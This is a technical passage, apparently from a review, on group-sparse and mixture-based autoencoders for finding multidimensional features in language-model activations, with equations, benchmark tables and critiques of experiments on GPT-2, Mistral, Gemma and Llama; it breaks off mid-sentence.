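Engels also has broader doubts about the approach. A model may contain more multidimensional structures than any dictionary could list. An SAE with one latent per vocabulary token can reconstruct the model's input embeddings perfectly with a single active latent. Yet the embeddings probably contain more structures than there are tokens, such as the rough circle formed by the weekdays, and a sparse reconstruction objective does not reward learning them. Success is also hard to measure, because a group of related latents might be one multidimensional feature or several one-dimensional features that often occur together, and researchers have only a few known circles to check against. Engels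 expects Matryoshka SAEs and clustering to be hard to outperform, and suggests that progress may require studying circuits, the computations in which a model uses its features. He thinks a good idea may exist in this area but isn't sure he would recommend the area to anyone who doesn't already have one in mind.

### How SASA works

Dalili and Mahdavi also worked on layer 7 of GPT-2, with larger groups and no ReLU. Their Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) computes its code in almost the same way as the Vanilla BSF. Each group $g$ has an encoder matrix $E_g$ that produces its $b$ latents, $z_g=E_gx$, and only the $k$ groups with the longest vectors add their contributions $D_gz_g$ to the reconstruction. SASA differs in its loss, which for $n$ activations is

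$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_g\lVert D_gE_g\rVert_* .$$

The matrix $D_gE_g$ turns an activation into the group's contribution to the reconstruction. Its singular values measure how strongly it transmits each of up to $b$ perpendicular directions, and the nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is their sum. Penalising this sum pushes weak directions towards zero, much as the L1 penalty does with weak latents. A group of six latents can then use only two dimensions to represent a two-dimensional feature.

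The nuclear norm of $D_gE_g$ equals the smallest value of $\tfrac12(\lVert D_g\rVert_F^2+\lVert E_g\rVert_F^2)$ over all pairs of matrices with the same product, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries, so penalizing it acts like weight decay on the encoder and decoder. The penalty depends only on the weights, so using another latent in an active group adds no penalty. Another loss term trains latents that have stopped firing to reconstruct the error left by the active groups.

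### What the recovery theorem covers

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the SASA loss favours one group per feature, but their proof covers only a feature that occurs alone. They assume that activations are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in a subspace of $d_f\ge2$ dimensions, that each group has at least $d_f$ latents, and that only one group can be active at a time. If $0<\lambda<t^2/d_f$, every global minimum of the expected loss assigns almost all activations to a single group, and that group's matrix $D_gE_g$ spans exactly the feature's subspace.

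The proof compares ways of dividing the sphere between groups. Any part of the sphere with nonzero probability varies in all $d_f$ directions, so a group that covers only that part must either leave some of the variation unexplained or add to the penalty for every direction. The same is true of a second group that covers another part of the same subspace. On a circle of radius 1 with $\lambda=0.1$, for example, one group can reach a loss of 0.19, but two groups that each cover two opposite quarters cannot get below about 0.33. With $\lambda=0$, both arrangements would reconstruct the circle perfectly and have the same loss, so the guarantee requires the nuclear-norm penalty as well as group selection.

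Real activations contain many features at once, and the encoder then has to identify the right groups from their sum. The theorem doesn't cover this. Dalili and Mahdavi point to an older result on a group version of orthogonal matching pursuit. If the dictionary is known and the directions in each group are perpendicular, that procedure finds the right $k$ groups in noiseless data whenever

$$k<\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big),$$

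where $\mu$ is the largest cosine between the subspaces of two different groups. Ten active groups would require $\mu$ to be below 0.053. Dalili and Mahdavi measured the overlap in a SASA trained on GPT-2 with ten active groups. Among its 500 most active groups, the median pair had a largest cosine of 0.131, so a typical pair already exceeds the limit. SASA also selects groups in a single step, without the repeated refitting that the result relies on.

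Some evidence suggests that SASA can separate superposed features anyway. On the synthetic data with four features per activation, SASA with 64 active latents in groups of 16 needed an average of 1.0 to 1.2 groups to capture 90% of a feature's subspace. TopK SAEs split the 16-dimensional features in the same data when only 32 latents could be active. Dalili and Mahdavi had turned off the nuclear-norm penalty for the SASA test, so the theorem does not explain the result.

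### The comparison on GPT-2

The main experiment compares SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2 Small. Every autoencoder had 24,576 decoder directions and a target of 120 active latents per token, and was trained on 300 million tokens. SASA divided its latents into 4,096 groups of six and kept 20 groups active. The table compares SASA with the best of the other three on each measure. Scores for absorption and member prediction are averages over three training runs.

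| Measure | Best of the three SAEs | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions preserved (higher is better) | 99.7% (BatchTopK) | 98.7% |
| First-letter absorption, mean (lower is better) | 21.7% (TopK) | 11.3% |
| First-letter absorption, full (lower is better) | 21.4% (BatchTopK) | 8.7% |
| Concept-family absorption, mean (lower is better) | 46.4% (Matryoshka) | 23.9% |
| Concept-family absorption, full (lower is better) | 25.0% (TopK) | 10.9% |
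| Member prediction (higher is better) | 68.9% (BatchTopK) | 86.2% |
| Automated explanation (higher is better) | 88.4% (Matryoshka) | 83.2% |

The first-letter test identifies the main latents that indicate a word's first letter, then measures the share of the letter's direction that other latents supply instead. Mean absorption is the average of this share. Full absorption counts the cases in which all the main latents are inactive and another latent supplies a large part of the direction.

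SASA's lead on this test depends on the settings. Dalili and Mahdavi repeated the test for three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity, and SASA had the lowest mean absorption in only four of the nine combinations. With 24,576 directions and 60 active latents, for example, BatchTopK scored 9.1% and SASA 10.7%. The full absorption measure also favours SASA because it scores latents one at a time, and a latent in a group is zero only when the whole group is off. A latent that fires weakly alongside its group therefore never counts as fully absorbed, even if it contributes almost nothing.

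The concept-family test fits SASA's purpose better. It covers ten families, including weekdays, months, countries, colours and animals, and measures whether the units that detect a family respond to all of its members. SASA had the lowest mean absorption in all nine combinations, although the difference nearly vanished in the largest dictionary with 240 active latents (58.1% against 58.6% for TopK). A group keeps a family together much better when few other groups are active. With 24,576 directions, SASA's absorption rose from 5.5% with ten active groups to 45.7% with 40.

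This test compares whole SASA groups with single latents from the other SAEs. The score therefore doesn't depend on the arbitrary axes inside a group, but each group has six directions to cover a family, while a single latent has one. It would be fairer to compare each group with a set of six latents that tend to fire together in a plain SAE.

Member prediction measures whether a unit that detects a family also indicates which member is present, such as which weekday the text mentions. Dalili and Mahdavi trained a classifier on the six latents of one SASA group or on up to six latents of another SAE, so all methods could use the same number of directions. SASA led by 17 percentage points, its largest advantage in the comparison apart from those involving absorption.

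The selection rule still favoured groups. A unit qualified only if it fired on at least half of the family's examples, which would usually exclude a latent for a single weekday. A plain SAE could therefore have one clean latent for each day, and so identify the day perfectly, without those latents qualifying. The result shows that units responding to a whole family carry more information about its members in SASA than in the other SAEs, but not that the other SAEs lack this information. When each method could use up to 24 directions, SASA reached 94.8% and BatchTopK 86.7%.

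SASA was worse on the other two measures. The first is GPT-2's loss when its activations are replaced with their reconstructions, scaled so that 0% is the loss with activations set to zero and 100% is the loss with the original activations. SASA falls 1.3 percentage points short of 100%, three to four times the shortfall of the other SAEs. Some shortfall is likely even if grouping is right for many features, because the other SAEs can use any 120 latents, while SASA must use 20 complete groups of six, even for one-dimensional features.

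For the explanation score, a language model describes a unit from examples of text that activates it, then uses the description to predict where the unit will activate in new text. The three SAEs scored between 86.3% and 88.4%. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group combining several related values is harder to capture in a single description. This is plausible, but groups that mix loosely related features would also lower the score.

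Two of the groups they examined in GPT-2 are consistent with both explanations, which is the ambiguity that worried Engels. One group responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six-dimensional space. The other has separate clusters for sports, championships and awards. Both look more like sets of related categories that share a subspace than a single continuous feature such as the weekday circle.

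Dalili and Mahdavi also show the months in a circle inside the first group, but they fitted a linear map to put the averages for the 12 months in calendar order. With six latents and 12 points, such a map would explain about half the variance even if the codes were random, so the circle is weak evidence. Their month ring in Mistral 7B is stronger evidence because it appears in the principal components of one group without fitting to the calendar.

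In Mistral, two groups supplied most of the activity on month names among the SASA groups selected for responding to them. In a published SAE, the top 12 latents supplied only 28% of the activity among its selected latents. Two groups of eight contain 16 directions, however, so SASA reduced the number of units to inspect but not the number of directions. The published SAE also had twice as many latents, over three times as many active per token and twice the training data. These differences also affect the first-letter results on Mistral, where mean absorption was 66.1% for the published SAE and 25.9% for SASA. Training differed even in the GPT-2 comparison, where SASA used normalised activations and a gradual increase in learning rate at the start, and the other SAEs used neither.

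### Steering Mistral 7B

The steering experiment tests whether Mistral uses the subspaces that SASA finds. Dalili and Mahdavi chose the group in layer 8 that best detected month names and the group that best detected weekday names. Each prompt gave a sentence containing a name, then repeated the sentence up to the name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They edited the activation at the name and measured the total probability that Mistral gave to month or weekday names as the next word.

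In the removal test, they deleted the part of the activation that lay in the group's eight-dimensional subspace. In the addition test, they replaced the name with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and added twice the group's average contribution for month or weekday names. They computed this average from four sentence templates and tested the addition on the other twelve.

| Edit | Probability of a month | Probability of a weekday |
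|---|---|---|
| Removal: no edit | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Removal: chosen group | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Removal: next-best group for the same concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Removal: group for the other concept | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Removal: random subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Addition: no edit | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Addition: chosen group | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| Addition: next-best group for the same concept | 7.2% | 11.3% |
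| Addition: group for the other concept | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| Addition: random direction | 5.9% | 5.9% |

Good controls show that the effect of the chosen groups doesn't come from the size of the edit. All the added vectors had the same length, and subtracting a random vector as long as the removed part had almost no effect. The month vector also raised the probability of months after sentences written for weekdays, from 0.6% to 56.8%, so it conveys the concept in different contexts. The failure of the next-best group suggests that Mistral's information about months is concentrated in one group, although removing that group left nearly half of the original probability.

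The experiment provides less evidence about whether a group is better than a single direction. The addition test used one fixed vector per concept, which could also come from a plain SAE latent or the average difference between activations with and without a month. None of the controls was a plain SAE. The measure also sums the probabilities of all months or all weekdays, so it tests whether the group represents the concept but not whether its internal coordinates determine which month is predicted. Dalili and Mahdavi changed Mistral's calendar predictions by moving activations around the month and weekday rings, but they defined those rings with principal components of the activations. A more relevant test would move activations along the ring inside a SASA group and check whether the predicted month changes in step.

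### Mixtures and sums

Group-sparse autoencoders represent an activation as a sum of contributions from several subspaces. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead assume that each activation comes from one region of activation space. They use a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s that generates an activation in three steps:

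1. Choose region $j$ with probability $\pi_j$.
2. Start at the region's centre $\mu_j$ and add $W_ju$, where the columns of $W_j$ are the region's main directions of variation and $u$ contains independent Gaussian coordinates.
3. Add Gaussian noise that is independent in each dimension, with variances given by the diagonal matrix $\Psi$.

The density of an activation is then

$$p(x)=\sum_j\pi_j\,\mathcal{N}\big(x\mid\mu_j,\;W_jW_j^\top+\Psi\big),$$

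and training adjusts the parameters to make the observed activations as probable as possible. As in ISA, rotating the coordinates inside a region changes nothing, so only the subspace is meaningful. MFA differs from ISA and SASA in giving each subspace its own centre, which need not be at the origin.

To decompose an activation, MFA computes the probability $R_j(x)$ that it came from each region and the most likely coordinates $\hat u_j$ within that region. The reconstruction is

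$$\hat x=\sum_jR_j(x)\,(\mu_j+W_j\hat u_j),\qquad \sum_jR_j(x)=1 .$$

If the model is certain about the region, this amounts to a group-sparse code with exactly one active group, plus a centre.

Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with up to 32,000 regions and ten directions per region on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National" whose directions of variation reflected how the text used the word. Others covered broad themes such as film genres. As the number of regions grew, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while Llama's remained mostly broad.

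Steering a model towards the centre of an MFA region worked better than steering with SAE latents in most settings, typically scoring about twice as high on a measure of coherence and agreement with the concept. MFA also outperformed SAEs at locating the part of an activation that carries a given variable, and it beat a strong supervised method on five of eight such tasks. However, MFA uses a large dictionary. Each region has a centre and ten directions, so 32,000 regions contain 352,000 vectors.

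Shafran and colleagues found that a mixture can still split a broad concept, such as emotions, across several neighbouring regions. This resembles tiling, except that each tile is a region with its own coordinates instead of a single direction.

The difference between a mixture and a sum matters most when several features are present at once. In the synthetic test of Fel and colleagues, each activation was the sum of points from four of 128 manifolds, and MFA recovered on average only 38% of the variance in each feature's contribution. For a rough explanation, suppose MFA has learned the right subspaces and finds the exact contribution in each. If it gives the four features equal weights of ¼, it recovers $1-(3/4)^2=44\%$ of the variance of each. If it gives all the weight to one feature, it recovers that feature completely and misses the other three, for an average of 25%. The weights are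 probabilities that each region alone produced the activation, so they cannot represent four features that are all present. A mixture could instead use a separate region for each combination of four features, but it would need about 10.7 million regions to cover all 128 features.

Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces MFA had learned but added up their contributions without requiring the weights to sum to one. Recovery rose from 0.38 to 0.88, so the subspaces were mostly right and the decoding rule was the main problem. They call the change a heuristic because the modified version no longer corresponds to a consistent model of how activations arise.

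Fel and colleagues also tested SMixAE, which Francel proposed in 2026 to find manifolds in language models. Like SASA, it uses units with several dimensions, but its codes cannot be negative. Francel had already noted that SMixAE failed on this kind of data, and its recovery was 0.71. Recovery rose to 0.85 after Fel and colleagues allowed negative values and selected groups by length. Both repairs bring the methods closer to the BSFs, which scored between 0.93 and 0.97.

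These scores don't show that sums describe language models better than mixtures do, because Fel and colleagues generated the data as sums. If they had drawn each activation from a single region, MFA would have had the advantage. MFA's results on Llama and Gemma are a reason not to dismiss it, but its usefulness for steering doesn't prove that activations come from one region at a time.

### Whether groups suit language

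Fel and colleagues suspect that groups are the wrong prior for language, based on the general principle that the prior should change where representations are hierarchical, overlapping, compositional or dependent on time. A fixed set of separate groups, with the active ones chosen separately for each token, captures none of these properties. They did not test this suspicion, since their experiments on real activations used vision models.

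They accept that language models contain manifolds. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* shows several in Llama 3.1 8B, found automatically by clustering SAE latents after training. Bhalla and colleagues describe one that represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Both reports come from researchers connected with Fel's company, so they are not independent evidence, but they suggest that the manifolds exist and that the disagreement is about which prior is right.

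SASA's results count against the strongest version of the suspicion, that groups are badly wrong for language. SASA kept concept families together better than the other SAEs at every setting tested on GPT-2. If groups were badly wrong, training should have filled them with unrelated latents, and a group selected for detecting weekdays would have had little information about which weekday was present. However, the comparison does not show that groups are the right prior, because a mismatched prior can still improve on a worse one, and plain SAEs are the weaker alternative in Fel and colleagues' argument too.

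Some of SASA's results fit their suspicion. The GPT-2 group for days, months, years and seasons puts several levels of a hierarchy in one flat subspace. The steep rise in family absorption as more groups become active suggests that concepts do not divide cleanly between groups. The lower reconstruction quality could be another sign of mismatch, but it is hard to interpret because a SASA code is much more restricted. Specifying which 120 of 24,576 individual latents are active takes about 1,089 bits, while specifying which 20 of 4,096 groups are active takes about 179. Comparing full description lengths, as Fel and colleagues did for DINOv3, would show whether this reduction in bits outweighs the larger error.

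Group size may partly explain the contrast between SASA and the 2024 attempt. Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann had used groups of two latents. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced their groups from six latents to two, mean absorption on concept families rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka SAE's 46.4%.

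## How many groups, how large, and which latents belong together

A plain SAE needs two main settings, the number of latents and the number that can be active. A group-sparse autoencoder also needs a group size, and it fixes which latents share a group before training starts. This assignment is arbitrary, since no latent represents anything yet. It starts to matter as the decoder directions specialise, but by then gradient descent can hardly change it.

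If a feature has more dimensions than a group has latents, it has to occupy several groups. Dalili and Mahdavi ran SASA with groups of eight latents and four active groups on synthetic activations that each combined four features. Features of up to eight dimensions took one group each, while those of 12 or 16 dimensions took about two. Two groups is the minimum for features of that size, but using two left too few active groups for the other features. SASA explained 98% of the variance within a feature's subspace for eight-dimensional features, but only 83–84% for those with 12 or 16 dimensions.

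Groups that are too large have spare directions, which other features can use. Suppose two unrelated one-dimensional features can either have a group each or share a group of two. If the penalty counts active groups, sharing makes no difference when one feature is present and halves the penalty when both are. Merging the features therefore never increases the penalty, and reduces it more if they often occur together. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three straight-line features in a single group of three.

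A similar problem occurred with crosscoders, autoencoders that use one code and two decoders to reconstruct the activations of two models. The crosscoder often assigned the same group to two unrelated features, one found only in the first model and the other only in the second. A single latent could not represent both, because both decoders would have to use the same activation, but a group can, because each decoder can use different coordinates. Reserving some groups for each model made these mergers much rarer, but an autoencoder trained on a single model has no such division to use.

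### How many dimensions a group uses

One way to choose a size is to train with large groups and measure how much of each group the codes occupy. Fel and colleagues did this on DINOv3 using the stable rank. Let $Z$ be a matrix whose rows are a group's codes on the inputs where it is active, after subtracting their mean, and let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of the codes along their principal axes. Then

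$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\lVert Z\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Z\rVert_2^2}=\frac{\sum_j\lambda_j}{\lambda_1},$$

where $\lVert Z\rVert_2$ is the largest singular value. The stable rank is 1 if all the codes lie on a line, 2 if they are spread evenly around a circle, and $b$ if they vary equally in all $b$ directions of the group. (The paper's appendix applies the formula to the covariance matrix instead, which squares the variances and gives a lower number unless they are all equal or zero.)

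The average stable rank levelled off near three as the group size rose to 16. Fel and colleagues conclude that DINOv3 features have two to four dimensions on average.

The conclusion depends on the measure, because stable rank compares the total variance with the variance along the strongest direction. Fel and colleagues also computed effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares, which gives weaker directions more weight. For groups of 16, effective rank was about 60–66% of the group size in the Vanilla and Grassmannian variants, or roughly ten dimensions. In the Group Lasso variant it was 17%, or fewer than three dimensions.

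A group can have a stable rank of three and an effective rank of ten. For example, if one direction has variance 1 and the other 15 have variance 0.13 each, the stable rank is 2.95 and the effective rank is about 11. The weaker directions could be real variation within the feature or traces of other features that overlap with the group, and neither measure can distinguish the two. "Two to four" is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many directions dominate a typical group, but the rest may also be used. Individual features can also differ from the average. The curve-orientation group in InceptionV1, for instance, may use six directions.

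Description length gives another estimate of the best group size. Larger groups leave a smaller reconstruction error to transmit but need more coordinates for each active group. At 20% distortion, about what classification and segmentation tolerate, the Grassmannian variant needed the fewest bits with groups of two to four. The best size fell as the number of groups grew, presumably because several small groups can then cover one feature. For the Vanilla variant, the best size was between one and three, so in some settings single directions did as well as any group. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and trust the general pattern more than any particular size.

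### Group size and rank in SASA

SASA's nuclear-norm penalty can remove unnecessary directions during training, so groups can start larger than they need to be. Dalili and Mahdavi tested it on synthetic activations that combined eight of 128 features, where each feature had between one and eight dimensions. SASA had 128 groups of ten latents and kept eight groups active. Dalili and Mahdavi defined a group's effective rank as the smallest number of singular values of $D_gE_g$ whose squares made up 90% of the total. This differs from the entropy measure above, which is also called effective rank.

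With the penalty, groups that had learned a one-dimensional feature had an effective rank of 4.2 instead of 7.1, while groups that had learned an eight-dimensional one hardly changed (7.9 instead of 8.1). The penalty therefore removes directions mainly where they are unnecessary. The variance explained fell only slightly, from 98.3% to 97.2%. But a rank of 4.2 is still far from 1, so a researcher could not infer a feature's dimension from the rank of its group.

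When Dalili and Mahdavi shrank groups on GPT-2 from six latents to two, family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, while first-letter absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%. They kept the number of active latents at 120, so the number of active groups also rose, from 20 to 60. Family absorption rises with the number of active groups even when group size is fixed, so this result is not clear evidence for larger groups.

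Their runs with 12,288 decoder directions let us compare group sizes at equal numbers of active groups. The table gives mean absorption on concept families, where lower is better.

| Group size | 15 active groups | 30 active groups | 60 active groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.3% | 29.2% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| 8 | 5.1% | 50.5% | not run |

Groups of four did worse than groups of two in every column. Groups of eight did best with 15 active groups and worst with 30, so much of the apparent benefit of larger groups may come from having fewer of them active. The comparison is imperfect because larger groups also mean more active latents and fewer groups in total, and scores for the same settings can vary by several percentage points between runs. Still, the results weaken the claim that groups of two failed in the 2024 experiments because they were too small.

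Other measures do not favour the largest groups either. With 120 active latents and up to 24 directions available to the classifier, SASA identified the members of concept families with 95.7% accuracy for groups of four and six, 92.4% for groups of two and 91.4% for groups of eight. First-letter absorption did not change consistently with group size. With 30 active latents, absorption was 7.7% for groups of two and 14.9% for groups of six, which makes sense if a first letter needs only one direction.

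### One feature in two groups

Features can be split across groups even when the groups are a suitable size. Jerpelea and Ananthram examined this in their synthetic test of the Grassmannian variant. The test had 128 features and 256 groups of three latents each, and no feature needed more than three latents.

They trained the autoencoder ten times, changing only the random seed, and counted how many groups it took to reconstruct each feature with an $R^2$ above 0.8. Each feature took one group, two groups or more than eight, and they treated more than eight as a failure. Lines, spheres, helices and tori nearly always fitted in one group, while the results for other shapes changed from run to run. Every feature fitted in one group in at least one run. The pattern was much the same when some features tended to occur together.

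Splitting persisted with 128, 256 and 512 groups. It occurred even with 128, where there is exactly one group per feature, so any feature that takes two groups leaves another without its own. Increasing the number of active groups from four to eight made the problem worse, and every feature was split.

The two groups split the feature's directions of variation between them, and their subspaces were nearly perpendicular. This differs from tiling, where each group covers a different part of the shape.

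To see how this arises, Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both groups in a pair began to respond to the same feature around the third epoch (pass through the data). The overlap between their subspaces rose to about twice the level for random pairs, then fell until the subspaces were almost perpendicular.

In their explanation, both groups first learn the feature's strongest directions. Each group receives gradients only from inputs that activate it, so training then reinforces the differences between them. Once the groups have separated, each reconstructs variation that the other misses, so removing either would raise the loss.

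Jerpelea and Ananthram say they don't fully understand the process. Two groups that hold complementary parts of a feature would reconstruct it best by firing together, but they usually can't, because only four groups are active for four features. Such pairs fired together more than chance would predict, but still not often. The researchers also tested two possible causes, the auxiliary loss for unused groups and a gradual change in the number of active groups during training, and found that neither contributed much.

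### Tournament Top-K

Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes the selection rule so that two groups with overlapping subspaces cannot both be active. It uses an overlap score $\Omega$ that considers only the directions each group actually uses, and it works as follows:

1. Train with ordinary selection for about 16 epochs, so that groups can begin to specialise.
2. For each activation after that, go through the groups from the longest code vector to the shortest, building a list of accepted groups.
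3. If the next group has an overlap above 0.1 with an accepted group, skip it and record a win for the accepted one. Otherwise, accept it.
4. Stop when the list contains $k$ groups.
5. If the overlap between two groups ever exceeds 0.5, make the result permanent. Whenever they meet again, keep the one with more wins, even if its code vector is shorter.

The rule needs two thresholds because many pairs that overlap early in training later settle on different features. While they overlap, they look the same as pairs that are about to split one feature. The lower threshold picks out true splits only about a third of the time, so its decisions apply to one activation and can be reversed on the next.

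Those temporary decisions help separate the two cases. If two groups share a feature, sometimes one is selected and sometimes the other, so each must learn to reconstruct the whole feature without the other. Their overlap then passes 0.5, which pairs did not reach under ordinary selection. Groups that represent different features become less similar and stop triggering the rule.

On the synthetic data with correlated features, Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. (The ordinary version's average $R^2$ is also 0.77, but that is a different measure.) This substantial improvement supports the idea that splitting comes from the path training takes. However, Jerpelea and Ananthram chose the thresholds by watching pairs whose true features they knew, which is impossible with a real model.

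The rule also assumes that overlapping groups represent the same feature. This is safe when the true subspaces are random, but related features in a language model may share directions. Among the 500 most active SASA groups in GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi found that 0.16% of pairs, about 200, had a largest cosine above 0.5. A tournament could repair these pairs if they are split features, but if they are distinct features that share a direction, it could prevent the autoencoder from using both on the same token.

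### Groups of different sizes

Since features differ in dimension, a dictionary with several group sizes seems a natural improvement. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried 128 single latents, 38 groups of two and 90 groups of three, hoping that each feature would settle in a group of the right size. They tested four selection rules, and all of them failed:

- Ordinary TopK favoured groups of three, whose code vectors tend to be longer. Most lines ended up in these groups, and recovery of the curved features collapsed.
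- Dividing each group's length by $\sqrt{b}$, where $b$ is its size, had the opposite effect and favoured single latents.
- Subtracting an amount proportional to the group's size failed in a similar way, although they could adjust the amount.
- Replacing TopK with JumpReLU and a penalty on the number of active units did not work either.

Simple geometry can explain the second failure. If an activation of length $a$ lies in a three-dimensional feature's subspace, a group spanning that subspace has a code vector of length $a$, which the correction reduces to $a/\sqrt3$. If three single latents lie along perpendicular axes in the same subspace, the squares of their values add up to $a^2$, so the largest value is at least $a/\sqrt3$. At least one single latent therefore always has a value equal to or greater than the group's corrected length, even though it usually reconstructs much less of the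 activation.

Assigning features to groups is a problem as well as selection. Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that a mixed dictionary would reach a lower loss than a uniform one if every feature were in its best group, but training never found that arrangement. They suggest that features become attached to groups in the first few epochs. Moving a feature to another group would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it, so gradient descent does not do it. They think something similar to Tournament Top-K may be needed but did not develop it.

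### Why latents stay in the wrong group

Individual latents face the same barrier. Under the group lasso penalty, the effect of a small change in one latent is

$$\frac{\partial\lVert z_g\rVert_2}{\partial z_i}=\frac{z_i}{\lVert z_g\rVert_2},$$

which depends only on latents in the same group. Suppose that the two directions of the weekday plane are in different groups. The penalty would be lower if they were together, but no term in the gradient connects them. To correct the mistake, one group would have to give up the feature its other latent represents and learn the missing weekday direction instead, and reconstruction would suffer in the meantime.

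In *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, Engels trained a group-sparse autoencoder on synthetic data, then shuffled its latents into the wrong groups and resumed training. Further training did not restore the correct groups. Engels thinks the original training succeeded only because the synthetic data were simple enough for related latents to start out together, and he doubts this would happen with real text.

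He sees other drawbacks to fixed groups. Most features may not need a group at all, and some may belong in several. Weekdays, for example, vary along more directions than the two that contain the circle, and it isn't clear whether the extra directions should form a separate group.

The simplest fix would be to periodically reassign latents to groups by Jaccard similarity, which for two latents is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. Engels thought this was worth trying, but the team never did. Brinkmann suggested treating any run of consecutive active latents as a group, so groups could be any size and vary between inputs. Engels believes that Brinkmann tested this without much success. A softer version would lower the penalty for pairs of active latents according to how close they are in the list, much like the overlapping neighbourhoods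 of topographic ICA.

Engels was most interested in learning the groups by giving each latent a position in a separate "group space" with one or two dimensions. Latents that fire together would move closer, and latents near each other would count as a group. Gradient descent can adjust these positions because they are continuous, but it can't adjust membership of a fixed group. The method also needs a force that pushes unrelated latents apart, or they would all collapse into one group. In one dimension, this repulsion makes it hard for latents to move past each other.

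Engels tried the idea on a simple table of two-dimensional positions before adding it to an autoencoder. The loss pulled members of the same pair to within 0.1 of each other and pushed other points at least 1 apart. When the training data showed one pair at a time, the method found the right pairs. When each pair appeared independently with probability 0.1, it still placed partners together, but the points formed a ring. Engels attributes this to attraction between unrelated pairs that happened to appear at the same time.

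That interference could be worse in real activations, where many features are present at once. With 100 latents in 50 such pairs, a latent fires with its partner on 10% of inputs and with any given unrelated latent on only 1%. But there are 98 unrelated latents, so its chance co-occurrences outnumber those with its partner by almost ten to one. A learned grouping would have to correct for how often latents fire together by chance, because raw co-occurrence does not.

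### Hierarchy and similarity

Groups can also express relationships other than a shared subspace. In *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, Li and Ren divide the latents into five groups and halve the sparsity penalty from each group to the next. The different penalties are intended to keep broad features such as "starts with S" separate from specific ones such as "short". The groups do not switch on or off as units.

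The earlier example of absorption shows how this could help. With an L1 penalty, two latents of size 1 have a total penalty of $w_1+w_2$, where $w_1$ is the weight on the general latent and $w_2$ the weight on the specific one. Replacing them with a single combined latent in the specific latent's group gives $\sqrt2\,w_2$. Absorption then stops lowering the penalty if $w_1$ is less than about $0.41w_2$, which requires the general latent to be at least two groups further down the sequence. If both latents are in the same group, the weights do not affect this comparison. The method therefore depends on general features ending up in the lightly penalised groups. This is plausible because they fire more often and so benefit more from a lower penalty, but the objective does not guarantee it.

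Li and Ren report less absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. They also cite negative correlations between groups as confirmation of a hierarchy, which is less convincing. If a general feature and a more specific one are in different groups, both should be active whenever the specific one is present, which would produce a positive correlation.

A commenter on *Negative Results on Group SAEs* had also used group sparsity to look for hierarchies and struggled even with toy data. The commenter proposed learning one direction shared by a group's members and removing it from each member, so that the general feature has its own dictionary entry. Overlapping hierarchies would remain difficult, because a member could belong under several general features.

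Another proposal encodes similarity in a graph. Researchers would connect latents that they expect to be related, with a weight $a_{ij}$ for each connection, and add the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_{i<j}a_{ij}(z_i-z_j)^2=\lambda z^\top Lz,$$

where the matrix $L$ is the graph Laplacian. The penalty is small when connected latents have similar values. This could suit a category and its subcategories, which should often be active together, but it does not suit the coordinates of a multidimensional feature. On a circle with coordinates $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ and a connection of weight 1, the sum is 0 at 45° and 2 at 135°, so the penalty favours some positions on the circle over others. The group lasso penalty is the same at every angle. A Gaussian prior with positive correlations inside each group has the same bias as the graph penalty, and both require researchers to specify the relationships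 before training, when they usually don't know what the latents will represent.

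## Separating what the context predicts from what is new

Group and graph penalties relate latents at the same token, and neither connects the code at one token with the code at the next. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues argue that this connection matters for language. They propose Temporal Feature Analysis, an autoencoder that divides each activation into a part that earlier tokens can account for and a part that is new. (The ICLR 2026 version of *Priors in Time* calls the method Temporal SAE. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, use nearly the same name for a different method, which encourages neighbouring tokens to have consistent codes.)

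### Independence and stationarity

A sequence is stationary if its statistics do not depend on position. Its average and variance are the same everywhere, and the correlation between two tokens depends only on how far apart they are. Independent draws from one distribution always form a stationary sequence, but a stationary sequence can also be strongly correlated, for example if each value tends to repeat the previous one. The prior of a plain SAE can therefore be wrong if codes at different positions are related, or if their distribution changes along the text.

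Lubana and colleagues show that ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs all share the prior described earlier, under which codes at successive positions are independent draws from one distribution. The number of active latents therefore has the same distribution at every position, though only TopK requires the same number on every token. An L1 SAE can use 20 latents on one token and 80 on another, but under its prior a high count is no more likely late in a long passage than at the start. For BatchTopK the result is only approximate, because the tokens in a batch share a fixed total number of activations, and each one used on one token leaves fewer for the others.

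Another proposition connects this limit to feature splitting. If activations lie on a manifold with more dimensions than the SAE has active latents, low reconstruction error requires some neighbouring points to use different sets of latents, much as in Dalili and Mahdavi's covering argument. The result does not depend on token order, so context matters only if it raises the dimension of the activations above the number of active latents.

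### Measurements on Gemma and Llama

Lubana and colleagues checked the prior against real activations by running Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on text from the Pile and measuring three things.

They estimated the dimension of the activations at each position. If $x$ and $x'$ are activations at position $t$ in two different texts, both scaled to length one, the estimate is

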